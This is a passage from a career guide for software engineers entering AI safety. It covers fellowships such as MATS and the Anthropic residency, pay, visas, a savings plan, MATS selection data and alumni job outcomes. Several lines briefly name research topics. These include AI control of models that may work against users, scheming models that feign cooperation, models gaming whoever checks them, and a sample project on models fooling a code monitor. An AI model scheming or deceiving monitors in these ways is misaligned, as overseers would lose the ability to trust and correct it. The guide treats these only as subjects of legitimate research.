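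About three quarters of fellows go on to the extension, which accounts for around 60% of all the time people spend at MATS. An engineer can therefore expect to spend nine to fifteen months there, with a chance to leave after three. They may need most of that time, since twelve weeks is enough to get an interesting result but often too short to find out whether it holds up.

MATS says it suits people who direct their own work, and it discourages those who mainly want taught courses or a credential. Some very good engineers are used to clear specifications and a steady flow of tickets, and they may dislike directing their own work. They can find out through a part-time project, which is less of a commitment than MATS.

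### What the fellowships study

Fellows usually work on subjects close to their mentor's existing work. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected the projects and streams that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp listed publicly as of December 2026, and labelled each with its research themes, such as mechanistic interpretability. Garg regards a project as a senior researcher's bet on what a newcomer should spend time on.

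At MATS, the tracks are empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. Most engineers will be interested in the empirical and security tracks. The Anthropic stream alone offers several subjects:

- AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it may be working against its users
- Scalable oversight, or how to supervise a model whose work people cannot easily check
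- "Model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour
- Model internals, security and the welfare of AI systems themselves

Another stream studies scheming, in which a model appears to cooperate while pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Its planned projects include measuring how often models aim to satisfy whoever is checking them instead of doing what the developer wanted. ARC's stream requires a strong mathematical background and is a poor fit for most engineers.

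The projects that mentors offer are a poor guide to where the jobs are, because most mentors are researchers and offer what they know how to supervise. In Zurek's count of job adverts, almost half of the postings at AI companies called for information security, but only one of MATS's seven tracks is in that field. An engineer who is equally drawn to interpretability and security should probably choose security.

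### Direct hiring, transfers and doctorates

Direct hiring is the best route for an engineer whose skills already match a job advert. The engineer immediately earns a full salary and starts producing research or a working system. At Anthropic, researchers and engineers share a single job title, and the candidates it interviews tend to be strong in either engineering or research, so an engineer shouldn't wait to become good at both before applying. The sensible approach is to apply for two or three suitable jobs before applying for any fellowship, and to use any rejections to decide what to learn next.

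An internal transfer suits someone who already works at a frontier AI company or could easily get an ordinary engineering job at one. The engineer keeps a full salary, learns the company's systems and gets to know the people who might hire them. Employers told MATS that companies often fill production safety jobs this way. Transferring to a research team is less certain, because those teams are more willing to hire outsiders, and the engineer has to compete with them.

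There seem to be no public figures on how many engineers try to transfer, how long they wait or how many succeed. Anyone relying on this route would be wise to ask during the interview how soon staff may change teams, and then to talk to someone who has transferred. It would also help to set a date, perhaps 18 months after joining, to leave if the transfer hasn't happened. Without one, a comfortable salary and a growing shareholding make it easy to stay in capabilities work indefinitely.

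A doctorate makes sense mainly for an engineer who wants to lead research or become a professor. Funded students receive a stipend, usually far below an engineer's salary, and produce a thesis and several papers. Someone who started in autumn 2027 would finish between 2031 and 2033. It is hard to choose a thesis topic that will still matter then, given how much AI has changed since 2022. A supervisor who lets students change direction quickly would reduce that problem.

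An engineer who only wants to run experiments can get some of the same practice in a quarter of the time through a fellowship with a one-year extension, which is also much easier to quit.

### Routes for experienced engineers

Many fellowships accept people of any age, but a staff engineer with 15 years' experience may not want to live in shared housing on $1,600 a week. In November 2026, Anthropic opened applications for a residency for staff-level engineers, technical founders and professors in quantitative subjects who want to move into AI safety full time. Applicants don't need a background in machine learning.

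Placements last six weeks, three months or six months, and pay at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Total pay therefore ranges from about $40,000 for six weeks at the lower rate to $250,000 for six months at the higher one. Each resident has a mentor, a computing budget, access to frontier models and time set aside for study. Anthropic's researchers outline the problems and match them to each resident's background. The company wants every resident to be able to continue in AI research afterwards, at Anthropic or elsewhere.

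Anthropic argues that as models improve, deciding what is worth doing becomes a larger part of AI research, and that senior people in other technical fields are often already good at this. That is plausible for someone who has repeatedly chosen the right technical problem and persuaded a team to work on it, but less so for a manager who hasn't done hands-on work for years. The residency is too new for anyone to know how often residents will get permanent jobs. Applications closed on 22 November, and Anthropic's announcement gives no date for another round.

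Given the invitation to founders, an engineer who spends four years building a serious technical business, then sells or closes it, may be a stronger candidate for this kind of programme afterwards. Starting a company first doesn't rule out AI safety work later, although the most useful work may have changed by then.

The MATS Residency is for people who already have a substantial body of work. It takes up to 30 residents a year, and its next application window opens in March 2027. Its Anchor track offers a two-year staff research post to engineers and evaluators whose work amounts to research, even if they have no academic record. The Bridge track is for researchers moving from another field and excludes people new to research. A third track supports people starting an organisation.

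A staff engineer who has built large systems but never run a study would fit Anthropic's description better than either of those MATS tracks. But MATS might count an internal report from the engineer's company if it answered a hard technical question, since MATS says that many of its strongest candidates have done their best work confidentially or outside a research job.

### Visas and location

Work authorisation limits which programmes an engineer can join. About half of MATS fellows are international. MATS provides J-1 visas, a type of American exchange visa, for fellows who come to Berkeley, but those who need one must take part full time. It offers no visa support for London, so foreign fellows must arrange their own permission to work there. The MATS Residency does support visas for people who relocate.

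For Astra, Constellation supports J-1 visas and, with approval from the student's university, work permission under American student visas. Anthropic did not sponsor visas for fellows who started in May and July 2026. Its fellows can work remotely, but only from the United States, Britain or Canada, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. An engineer in Nairobi with no right to work in those three countries would do better to apply to MATS in Berkeley or to ERA, and could join a SPAR project from home in the meantime.

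A fellowship visa doesn't carry over to a later job. A J-1 visa covers the exchange programme, so the new employer would normally have to sponsor a different visa. Most full-time research jobs at Anthropic also require a move to San Francisco. Engineers already in the United States on an H-1B work visa usually have only 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor or change their status, so they should not resign to study.

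### What the change costs

Published first-hand accounts mostly describe lost time and disappointment. Garg spent several years applying for short research jobs, and the last few months applying specifically in AI safety, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far". Each attempt meant reading through long lists of mentors and projects. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* recounts finishing a highly selective pre-university fellowship, expecting the next step to be fairly easy, and then struggling for six months to find one. It argues that almost all entry programmes are for researchers, even though the field's greatest shortage of people is not in research.

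yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, describes applying to several fellowships with a stronger record than most newcomers have. It included a first-author conference paper from undergraduate research. Neither of yeedrag's two referees came from a safety organisation: one was a professor and the other managed yeedrag's summer internship at an insurance company. An engineer can likewise ask an ordinary manager for a reference, provided the manager has seen them do something that resembles research.

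All three writers seem to be early in their careers. A mid-career engineer has more savings but also gives up more income, and may have a mortgage or children, which is good reason to stay employed for as long as possible. The long wait between applying and starting is another. MATS closed applications for winter 2027 on 6 September, sent offers in November and starts the programme on 19 January. OpenAI closed applications on 3 May for a programme that began on 14 September. Anyone who resigned on the day of either deadline would go about four and a half months without pay.

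### A 12-month plan

The example here is an American engineer who earns $150,000 a year before tax, spends $4,500 a month including rent and health insurance, and has no children. Anyone using the plan should replace these figures with their own.

In months 1 to 4, the engineer keeps their job and studies for about ten hours a week. They spend the first few weeks on a BlueDot course, then work through the transformer sections of ARENA's curriculum and do one small project, which they publish by the end of month 4. In month 3, they also apply for fellowships and two or three jobs.

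The end of month 4 is the first chance to stop. If the project is unfinished or the engineer found the work tedious, resigning would be a mistake. An engineer who enjoyed the work but ran out of time could join a SPAR project and decide again three months later.

**In months 5 to 7**, the engineer leaves the job and works full time on a second, larger project, ideally with a mentor. A place on ARENA would take about five weeks of this time. Living costs are $13,500, and another $1,500 should cover computing and a trip or two to meet people in the field. Answers to the fellowship applications arrive during this period.

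An engineer who doesn't have a fellowship place, a job offer or a paid research contract by the end of month 7 should stop, and start looking for an ordinary engineering job on the first day of month 8. Kind comments on a blog post or a mentor's suggestion to apply again next year are not sufficient reasons to carry on.

**In months 8 to 12**, an engineer with a place at MATS receives $19,200 for the main programme, or $14,400 after setting aside a quarter for tax. Living costs over the same period are $13,500 if the engineer keeps paying rent at home. About seven weeks of the extension would add $12,000 before tax, which roughly covers living costs for the last two months. The table compares this with the result if the engineer gets no offer and takes until the end of the year to find an ordinary job.

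| Months | With a fellowship | Change in savings | Without an offer | Change in savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Keeps job, studies, applies | None | Keeps job, studies, applies | None |
| 5–7 | Full-time project | –$15,000 | Full-time project | –$15,000 |
| 8–10 | Main programme | +$900 | Looks for an ordinary job | –$13,500 |
| 11–12 | Funded extension | About zero | Still looking | –$9,000 |
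| Total | | –$14,100 | | –$37,500 |

The engineer therefore needs close to $40,000 in savings before resigning. A fellow who didn't get the extension and was still looking for work in month 12 would have spent about $23,000. The lost salary is a larger cost than any of these. Eight months without the old job means losing $100,000 in pre-tax pay, and the fellowship and extension replace only about $31,000 of it.

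A more cautious engineer can wait for an offer, then resign just before the fellowship begins. This avoids almost all of the drain on savings, but the second project will be smaller and the application may be weaker. It is clearly the better plan for someone who has dependants or whose record is already good enough to win a place.

An engineer who stops at month 7 still has two published projects and a much better understanding of how AI models fail, which many ordinary employers now want. SPAR and AI Safety Camp remain open to people with full-time jobs, so the engineer can keep doing research in the evenings and apply again once they have new work to show.

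## How do fellowships choose people, and do their tests predict good work?

An engineer who leaves a job hoping for a fellowship takes a considerable risk, because the best-known programmes reject most applicants. MATS offered places to 5.7% of its summer 2026 applicants. Its selection process is reasonably good at finding people mentors want to work with, but much worse at predicting which of them will do the best work.

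The most detailed evidence is an unsigned set of 31 analyses, dated 10 May 2026, that almost certainly comes from MATS (2026) itself. It uses individual application records and mentors' private ratings, which an outsider would be unlikely to have. It also mentions that someone called Sanyu reran some of the data, and MATS's staff page *Sanyu Rajakumar* says that Rajakumar runs the application process. MATS doesn't seem to have published the full figures elsewhere, but its other pages are consistent with them. MATS tells applicants that it selects about 4–7% of them, and MATS's *Summer 2026* gives a cohort size of 120.

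An AI agent probably did much of the analysis, since the method notes refer to a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding tool. The commentary sometimes contradicts the tables, which are safer to rely on. For example, about 600 applicants reached mentors according to the commentary, but 804 according to the table.

### The odds

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first programme with open applications. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of those who completed the first stage, or about 7% of those who completed every stage, according to its co-director Ryan Kidd. The programme grew from 31 fellows and 7 mentors (MATS's *Summer 2022*) to 98 fellows and 57 mentors (MATS's *Summer 2025*), but these figures imply that the number of applicants grew much faster, from fewer than 100 to nearly 2,300. MATS also became more selective about mentors, accepting everyone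 who applied in summer 2022 and 27% of those who applied for winter 2026.

The table follows the summer 2026 applicants, using the counts in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Stage | People | Share of previous stage | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | – | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached mentors | 804 | 40.4% | 36.5% |
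| Drew interest from a mentor | 519 | 64.6% | 23.6% |
| Ranked by a mentor | 189 | 36.4% | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 66.7% | 5.7% |

A language model runs the first screen, which removes only people who clearly fall short. Most rejections come next, when a central score determines who can apply to individual mentors. Mentors then invite some applicants to interviews or work tests and rank the ones they would take. They ranked 189 (23.5%) of the 804 people who reached them. The 63 ranked applicants who got no offer went on a waiting list.

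The 5.7% is slightly higher than the 2025 rate because MATS offered more places to a similar number of applicants. Of the people who chose the empirical track, 6.4% received an offer, compared with 5.4% for technical governance and 2.2% for compute infrastructure, which might have seemed the natural choice for an infrastructure engineer. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of these offers came through a different one. MATS no longer lists compute infrastructure as a track.

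Other fellowships seem to publish much less about how they choose people, so it's hard to tell whether Astra or the Anthropic Fellows Program is easier to get into.

### How MATS scores an engineer

For empirical applicants in summer 2026, a language model graded the application materials and MATS combined the grades as follows:

Total = 0.50 × relevance × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

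Technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning + 0.30 × software + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance is 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matches the research they want to do, 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it is distant. This score applies only to research skills. Software makes up 10.5% of the total, because it is 30% of a component that is worth 35%.

Suppose a strong backend engineer applies after one research project in an unrelated field. The scores here are invented, and they are out of 100 to make the arithmetic easier to follow, though MATS's real scores run from 0 to 4. The last two columns show the same engineer after finishing a good project on, for example, how easily models can fool a code monitor.

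| Component | Weight | Score now | Points | Score after project | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 50% × relevance | 40 (distant) | 12.0 | 55 (direct) | 27.5 |
| Machine learning | 17.5% | 45 | 7.9 | 45 | 7.9 |
| Software | 10.5% | 95 | 10.0 | 95 | 10.0 |
| Mathematics | 7% | 60 | 4.2 | 60 | 4.2 |
| Soft skills | 15% | 70 | 10.5 | 70 | 10.5 |
| Total | | | 44.6 | | 60.1 |

The project adds 15.5 points, while raising the software score from 95 to 100 would add half a point. One project might not persuade the grader that the engineer's experience is directly relevant, but moving from distant to adjacent would still add 5 points, even with no improvement in research skills.

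How the engineer describes the work also matters. The language model rates each skill as familiar, applied or expert, according to MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* (10.0 is the summer 2026 cohort). An "applied" rating requires concrete evidence from a project or job, so a list of tools at the bottom of a CV is worth little. MATS bans applicants from having a model write the application for them unless a particular test allows it, and may disqualify people who break this rule.

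MATS chose the weights by judgement. Its *Are the composite weights right?* later estimated which weights would have best predicted mentors' rankings, using data on the 480 applicants who reached that stage. The best weights were 57% for research skills, 23% for mathematics, 15% for software and 5% for soft skills. Machine learning surprisingly got zero, perhaps because its score overlaps with the others. The new weights predicted the rankings only slightly better than the old ones, so they are at best a rough guide to what mentors want.

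Mentors also look for different skills depending on their research area. In MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, mathematical skill best predicted which applicants interpretability mentors put on their lists, while software skills and soft skills mattered most to mentors working on AI control and oversight. A good software engineer with average mathematics should probably apply to the control and oversight streams first.

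### The coding test

Before summer 2026, MATS used a general programming test from CodeSignal, a company that sells hiring assessments. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the test scores with who got in and with mentors' later ratings of the fellows.

The AUC, or "area under the curve", measures how well scores predict admission. It is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The measure for ratings is a correlation, which runs from –1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

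| Cohort | Applicants | AUC for admission | Fellows with ratings | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | –0.11 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | –0.18 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | 0.02 |

Test scores predicted fairly well who got in, perhaps partly because reviewers looked at them, but they didn't predict which fellows impressed their mentors. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

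That recommendation goes further than the data support, because mentors rate only the people MATS admits, a problem statisticians call range restriction. Suppose coding ability does help, and nearly everyone MATS admits scores between 500 and 600 on a test where many applicants score 300. Mentors never see how the applicants who scored 300 would have done, and the difference between 540 and 570 may be too small to affect anyone's research.

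The few applicants who get in with low coding scores usually have another strength, such as an excellent paper, that also helps them do well. This can push the correlation between coding scores and performance among fellows to zero or below, even if better coding would help every fellow.

MATS's central score shows a similar drop. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the score's AUC for predicting mentors' rankings was 0.82 among all empirical applicants but 0.68 among those who reached mentors. The higher figure is partly circular, since people with low scores rarely reached a mentor who could rank them.

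The three cohorts show that the coding test was little use for choosing between people who were already good enough to get in, but they can't show that low scorers would make equally good fellows. MATS could find out by admitting some low scorers at random, but that would be a big sacrifice with only 120 places.

In summer 2026, MATS sent mentors 14 applicants who had missed the usual cutoff, because they had top coding scores. Mentors ranked five of them (36%), compared with 19% of all the empirical applicants they saw. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* calls this clear added value. But the sample is tiny, and mentors' interest in an applicant doesn't show that the applicant will do good research.

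MATS still uses a coding test but has changed it since then. In autumn 2026, applicants had to write evaluations of a language model's output and could use an AI assistant, which is much closer to the work fellows do. The latest version takes three to five hours, according to MATS, and applicants are also assessed on research taste. Nobody has yet published evidence on whether the new tests predict performance better.

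### References, publications and everything else

Application data predicted mentors' ratings poorly. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined coding scores, education, skills and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' judgements. Together, these explained 8% of the variation in ratings in cohort 7.0, 34% in cohort 8.0 and 26% in cohort 9.0. The rest would include how well the fellow and mentor worked together, whether the project proved feasible, and noise.

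Even those percentages may be too high. With five to nine inputs and only 55 to 67 fellows, a model would explain roughly 9–17% of the variation by chance, so the 8% is no evidence of predictive power. However, the data cover only people who were selected, and this range restriction might hide some real predictive power.

The ratings are also a rough measure. Mentors score fellows on technical skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounted for 60–69% of the variation across all four. A mentor who is pleased with a fellow's results probably rates them higher on everything else too.

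In MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, a reviewer's opinion of the applicant's publication record was the most consistent predictor, and it somewhat predicted both mentors' ratings and later publications. The link to later publications is unsurprising, but the finding is one more reason for an engineer to finish a piece of research before applying.

In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of the applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who didn't. They ranked only 4.4% of applicants with a referee from an ordinary company outside AI.

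People with a referee at a safety organisation have usually done some safety research, which mentors would value anyway, so an engineer shouldn't assume that a famous referee would nearly triple their chances. In cohort 9.0, fellows with a referee at a safety organisation received slightly higher ratings on average (7.65 against 7.31 out of 10), but MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that the reference added no information beyond the reviewers' scores.

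### Hiring engineers elsewhere

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the effective altruism movement, found something similar when it studied its own hiring of engineers in 2022. Of its 85 applicants, 48 passed the first screening and 45 then passed a short interview. Ten dropped out, and eight of the remaining 35 passed a trial task.

The centre found that passing any stage had no clear relationship with years of experience, a senior or managerial title, a job at a leading technology company, a higher degree or fewer typos. Some applicants with impressive CVs failed, and some with little experience or formal education got through. The centre advised people to apply when in doubt.

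The study avoids part of the problem with MATS's coding data, because its first stage includes everyone who applied. But it is too small to prove that experience is irrelevant. Only seven applicants had worked at a leading technology company, and the data were compatible with anything from a tenfold disadvantage to a twentyfold advantage for them at the trial task. The centre also did not look at how well its hires did their jobs. The study is better evidence against rejecting applicants based on their CVs than evidence that any particular test works.

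Fellowships can test applicants on the work itself instead of judging their CVs. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, runs a separate selection process for the MATS fellows he supervises. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on a research problem of their choice and write up what they learned. About 32 would then do five weeks of paid online training, ending with a two-week project in pairs, and about eight would go on to the full programme.

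Twenty-three of Nanda's trainees also applied to MATS in the ordinary way for summer 2026, and 14 of them failed the central score. Mentors ranked eight of those 14, almost the same proportion as among the nine who passed. This shows that an experienced mentor can want people who fail the central score. It doesn't prove that Nanda's method finds better researchers, because he may have done much of the ranking himself.

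A long trial takes a lot of the organiser's time, and unpaid tasks favour applicants who can spare a weekend. But an engineer with a thin research record may have a better chance with Nanda's process than with one that starts with a CV.

### Do fellowships choose the right people?

A test can predict mentors' opinions perfectly and still choose the wrong people if mentors want the wrong things. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, made roughly this criticism in a public exchange with Kidd in late 2025. He said the quality of the typical MATS participant had fallen over the last few cohorts, and claimed that half of them couldn't really explain by the end of the programme why AI might threaten humanity's existence. He allowed that they might be better machine learning researchers than the early participants, but said they contributed less to the field.

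Habryka blamed the pay and prestige of AI research jobs, which are now among the highest in the world. In his view, they attract people to MATS who mainly want one of those jobs and who learn to look good on whatever the program measures. If he is right, a falling acceptance rate is not reassuring, because more competition means more people trying to game the tests.

Kidd replied that participants' technical ability had consistently risen, judging by mentors' ratings, the jobs people got and coding scores. From his own experience, he thought the claim about half of participants was wrong. He agreed that more mentors now care mainly about carrying out research well, and that participants spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than three years earlier. He thought both changes were good.

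MATS's later analysis doesn't support Kidd's claim about ratings. The average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from cohort 6.0 to cohort 9.0. The analysis doesn't support Habryka's claim of a steep decline in quality either, since such a decline should have lowered the ratings unless mentors had also lowered their expectations. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* warns that quality can't be observed directly and that the measures changed between cohorts. Higher coding scores are weak evidence of better researchers because the scores had little to do with ratings.

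A participant in cohorts 4.0 and 8.0 gave a more mixed account, guessing that quality had gone down slightly. They remembered more outstanding people in cohort 4.0, but also more very incompetent ones. Most people in cohort 8.0 were very concerned about catastrophic risk, though some seemed never to have thought much about it. In an informal poll, a significant minority seemed to have pre-ordered a new book on the subject.

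Fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for commitment to the mission, with correlations of –0.29, –0.33 and –0.14 in the three cohorts. This is weak evidence for Habryka's view, because it could mean that a coding test favours people who care less about safety. But range restriction could produce the same pattern if MATS admitted weaker programmers only when they were unusually committed.

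MATS tries to select people who understand AI risks. In summer 2026, it asked applicants to rank different risks and scored how closely their rankings matched a reference list, according to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* An applicant could learn the expected order in an afternoon, so this doesn't really address Habryka's worry about people gaming the process.

Habryka's "half" is one person's impression and is probably too high. But the average fellow does seem likely to know less about the arguments for catastrophic risk than the average fellow did in 2022, when MATS could fill a small cohort with people who had been reading about them for years. How much that matters depends on the work. An engineer can run a well-designed evaluation well without strong views on AI strategy, but someone who decides what to evaluate needs to know which dangers matter most.

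### What a rejection means

The meaning of a rejection depends a lot on the stage. The first screen removed only 212 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, so someone who fails it probably has a serious gap in their record or sent a careless application.

The central score eliminated another 1,187 applicants. A strong software engineer rejected at this stage most likely lacked visible, relevant research. Mentors ranked only about 2% of the empirical applicants whose scores were in the bottom three fifths, so reapplying with the same CV would probably be a waste of time, but one good project could change the result.

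Rejection by mentors is much weaker evidence of an applicant's ability. Even among applicants who scored in the top fifth, 71% didn't get onto any mentor's list. Most mentors take only one or two fellows, and they may turn down someone excellent because another applicant has already worked on the same problem.

*My MATS 11.0 application experience* shows how much luck is involved. The applicant, who applied for autumn 2026, had three papers in mathematics and automated planning but no machine learning experience on their CV. They scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, which seemed to be near the bottom of the range. Astra and OpenAI's fellowship had already rejected them, and eight of the nine MATS streams they applied to also rejected them. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, accepted them, apparently because of a detailed research proposal.

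The whole application took 35 to 40 hours. The author thinks about 24 would have been enough, and recommends applying to three to five streams and spending more time on each. The first stage took two hours, so only applicants who pass it spend much time applying.

People who reapply do better on average. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of new ones. Some of the difference must come from who reapplies, since people who came close the first time have more reason to try again. MATS says that an earlier rejection doesn't count against anyone, and that it often accepts people after several attempts. Applications for summer 2027 open on 17 December 2026.

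A fellowship rejection is also poor evidence about whether an engineer could do an engineering job in AI safety. MATS bases about a tenth of an applicant's total score on software skill because it is choosing researchers. An engineer MATS rejects for lack of research could still be a good candidate for a job like running evaluations at METR, where research taste is only a bonus.

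## Do people who finish these programmes find jobs in the field?

Most people who finish a leading fellowship go on to do some kind of AI safety work, but a much smaller share seem to have a steady job in it. The programmes train people faster than the field has been creating jobs. Employers mostly hire people who can work with little supervision, because there are too few senior researchers to train the rest.

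### The published figures

The best-known figure comes from MATS, which reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded an organisation. These figures cover people who took part before 2025, according to Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found a similar share by looking up people from nine fellowships on LinkedIn. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* gives a figure for Astra's first cohort, Anthropic counts the fellows it later hired, and ARENA surveys its participants on the last day of the programme.

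| Programme | People counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | Alumni from before 2025 | About 80% work in AI safety; about 10% co-founded an organisation |
| Nine fellowships, including MATS | 647 LinkedIn profiles | About 80% work in AI safety |
| Astra | First cohort | Over 80% work full-time in AI safety |
| Anthropic Fellows | Past cohorts | Over 35% joined Anthropic full-time to work on AI safety |
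| ARENA, January–February 2026 | 29 participants | 4 in hiring processes, 24 applying or planning to |
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 26 participants | 6 with a full-time AI safety job, 6 more in hiring processes |

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were working on alignment, with 49% in a job or internship and 29% doing independent research. Independent research can mean studying models alone on a six-month grant, which few engineers who need a steady income would consider a job.

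The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, so there were about 157 in total. The true share working in the field could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't respond worked in it, to 90%, if all of them did. MATS said at the time that it was also looking up alumni's jobs from public information. If the 80% comes from that search, it avoids most of the problem of missing replies, but it may still count independent research as work.

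A smaller follow-up by MATS covers 18 fellows about five months after their extension ended in July 2024. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety. Of the 18, six were independent researchers, four were doing doctorates and three had no paid position. The write-up gives both one and three as the number working at an established safety organisation. Most had hoped to join a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so succeeding. One person got a technical job at such a company, outside safety.

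The market has changed since then. More than 200 people have joined the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025. Its 35% figure is probably the most useful in the table because it covers full-time jobs with one named employer. According to a notice for the programme's economics and policy track, 25–50% of fellows in previous cohorts received an offer, though Anthropic does not guarantee one.

Clay's 80% is much rougher. Clay used AI tools to extract the data, judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, and calls the result directional. The profiles included people who were still on a fellowship, and people who have left the field may not list an old fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay also estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier AI companies but not on their safety teams.

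Other programmes publish less about job outcomes. SPAR doesn't seem to give an employment rate, although *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* (Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias, 2025) mentions that past projects led to full-time job offers. BlueDot Impact has trained over 7,000 people and says that "hundreds" of them now work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or UK AISI. If "hundreds" means 300, that's about 4%, which would be unsurprising for short courses that attract many people who are only curious.

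MATS ran another voluntary alumni survey in 2025, with 123 respondents. It warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. The employment figures also look wrong. Added up across cohorts, they show 95% of respondents at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier AI companies, whereas the survey's commentary gives the share at safety organisations as 50–80% or more. Respondents may have been able to choose both categories, but 81% at frontier companies is far higher than any other share MATS has reported for them. Neither figure is a sound basis for a career decision.

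### What difference does a programme make?

Jobs that participants start after a programme aren't always a result of it. In ARENA's latest results, six of the 26 participants finished with a full-time AI safety job due to start within four months, but ARENA reports that all six had their offers before the course began. Two others were in hiring processes that came about because they attended, which is better evidence of an effect, although neither had a job yet.

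The same problem is harder to see with fellowships. MATS accepts about one applicant in 18, and looks for research skill, relevant experience and good references, which employers also want. The people it accepts might well have found safety jobs without it.

A fair test would compare fellows with people who almost became fellows. MATS uses a numerical cut-off to decide which applicants reach mentors, but comparing applicants just above and just below it would reveal very little about the effect of the fellowship. The two groups should be nearly identical on average, so any later difference in their employment would probably come from passing the cut-off. However, mentors almost never choose applicants who barely passed, so hardly anyone in either group would become a fellow.

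The mentors' rankings would allow a better comparison. Suppose MATS compared the last 60 people to get offers in summer 2026 with the next 60 on the waiting list in the same mentors' rankings, and looked up everyone's job two years later. If 45 of the first group (75%) and 33 of the second (55%) worked in AI safety, the offers would have raised the share working in the field by about 20 percentage points, from the 55% who would have done so anyway.

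With groups this small, the real effect could be from about 3 to 37 points, so MATS would need to combine several cohorts. The estimate would also be slightly too high, because mentors presumably rank the better applicants first.

Many people on the waiting list would later get into a fellowship. MATS found that 569 of its summer 2026 applicants, or 26%, had applied before. The test would therefore compare an offer from MATS with whatever a rejected applicant did instead, which might be joining Astra or reapplying to MATS. This is the right comparison for an engineer deciding whether to accept a place.

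Nobody seems to have done such a study. Clay lists the effect of fellowships as an open question and is looking for collaborators to work on it.

For now, the best evidence is what alumni say helped them. In the 2025 survey, 32 said that MATS had helped by improving their research or technical skills, 30 by strengthening their résumé, 24 through professional connections and 21 through a reference from their mentor. Thirteen mentioned one-to-one support from MATS staff. According to MATS's analysis, alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials, but this is true only if the counts for résumés, connections and references are added together, which may count the same person several times.

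Just over half of the alumni in the 2024 survey had applied for a job and got past the first interview, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Only 8% said that MATS had contributed nothing to their progress, but people who got a job can't easily know whether they would have got it anyway. One respondent, a former machine learning engineer, thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder.

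### More fellows than new posts

Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. McAleese's estimate of technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, or grew roughly 25% a year. If the whole field, 1,100 people in his 2025 estimate, grows at that rate, it will add 275 posts in a year, or about one for every eight fellows.

That ratio makes the chances of finding a job look worse than they are, because it includes too many job-seekers and too few jobs. The table corrects both errors, starting from the middle of Zurek's range.

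| Adjustment | Fellows looking for work | Posts to fill |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 2,250 | 275 |
| 11% go on to another fellowship | 2,000 | 275 |
| 22% of the rest study for a doctorate | 1,560 | 275 |
| The field has 2,500 people, not 1,100 | 1,560 | 625 |
| 10% of them leave the field each year | 1,560 | 875 |

The 11% comes from Clay's LinkedIn profiles. It may be too low, because people often leave less prestigious fellowships off their profiles. The figure was 20% among alumni of ERA, the Cambridge fellowship, and using that instead would lower the count of job-seekers by about another 150.

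The 22% figure is much weaker evidence because it comes from MATS's follow-up of 18 people. Further study also only delays the job search, so a fellow who starts a doctorate in 2026 will probably be looking for work by 2031.

McAleese's job total leaves out many company staff. Using Glass.ai's count for the big companies would raise it to about 1,350 and the yearly growth to about 340 posts. The larger figure of 2,500 is in line with an estimate by Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact, who said in October 2026 that two to three thousand people work full time on making AI go well. The 10% turnover is an assumption. It counts only people who leave the field, because someone who moves between safety organisations fills one post and vacates another.

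After these corrections, there are still nearly two fellows for every post, and many of the posts wouldn't suit them. Research was a main requirement in 43% of the job adverts Zurek analysed. If the same share holds for the 875 posts, only about 375 would be for researchers. There would then be about four fellows per research post, not counting the experienced engineers and new PhDs who apply without doing a fellowship.

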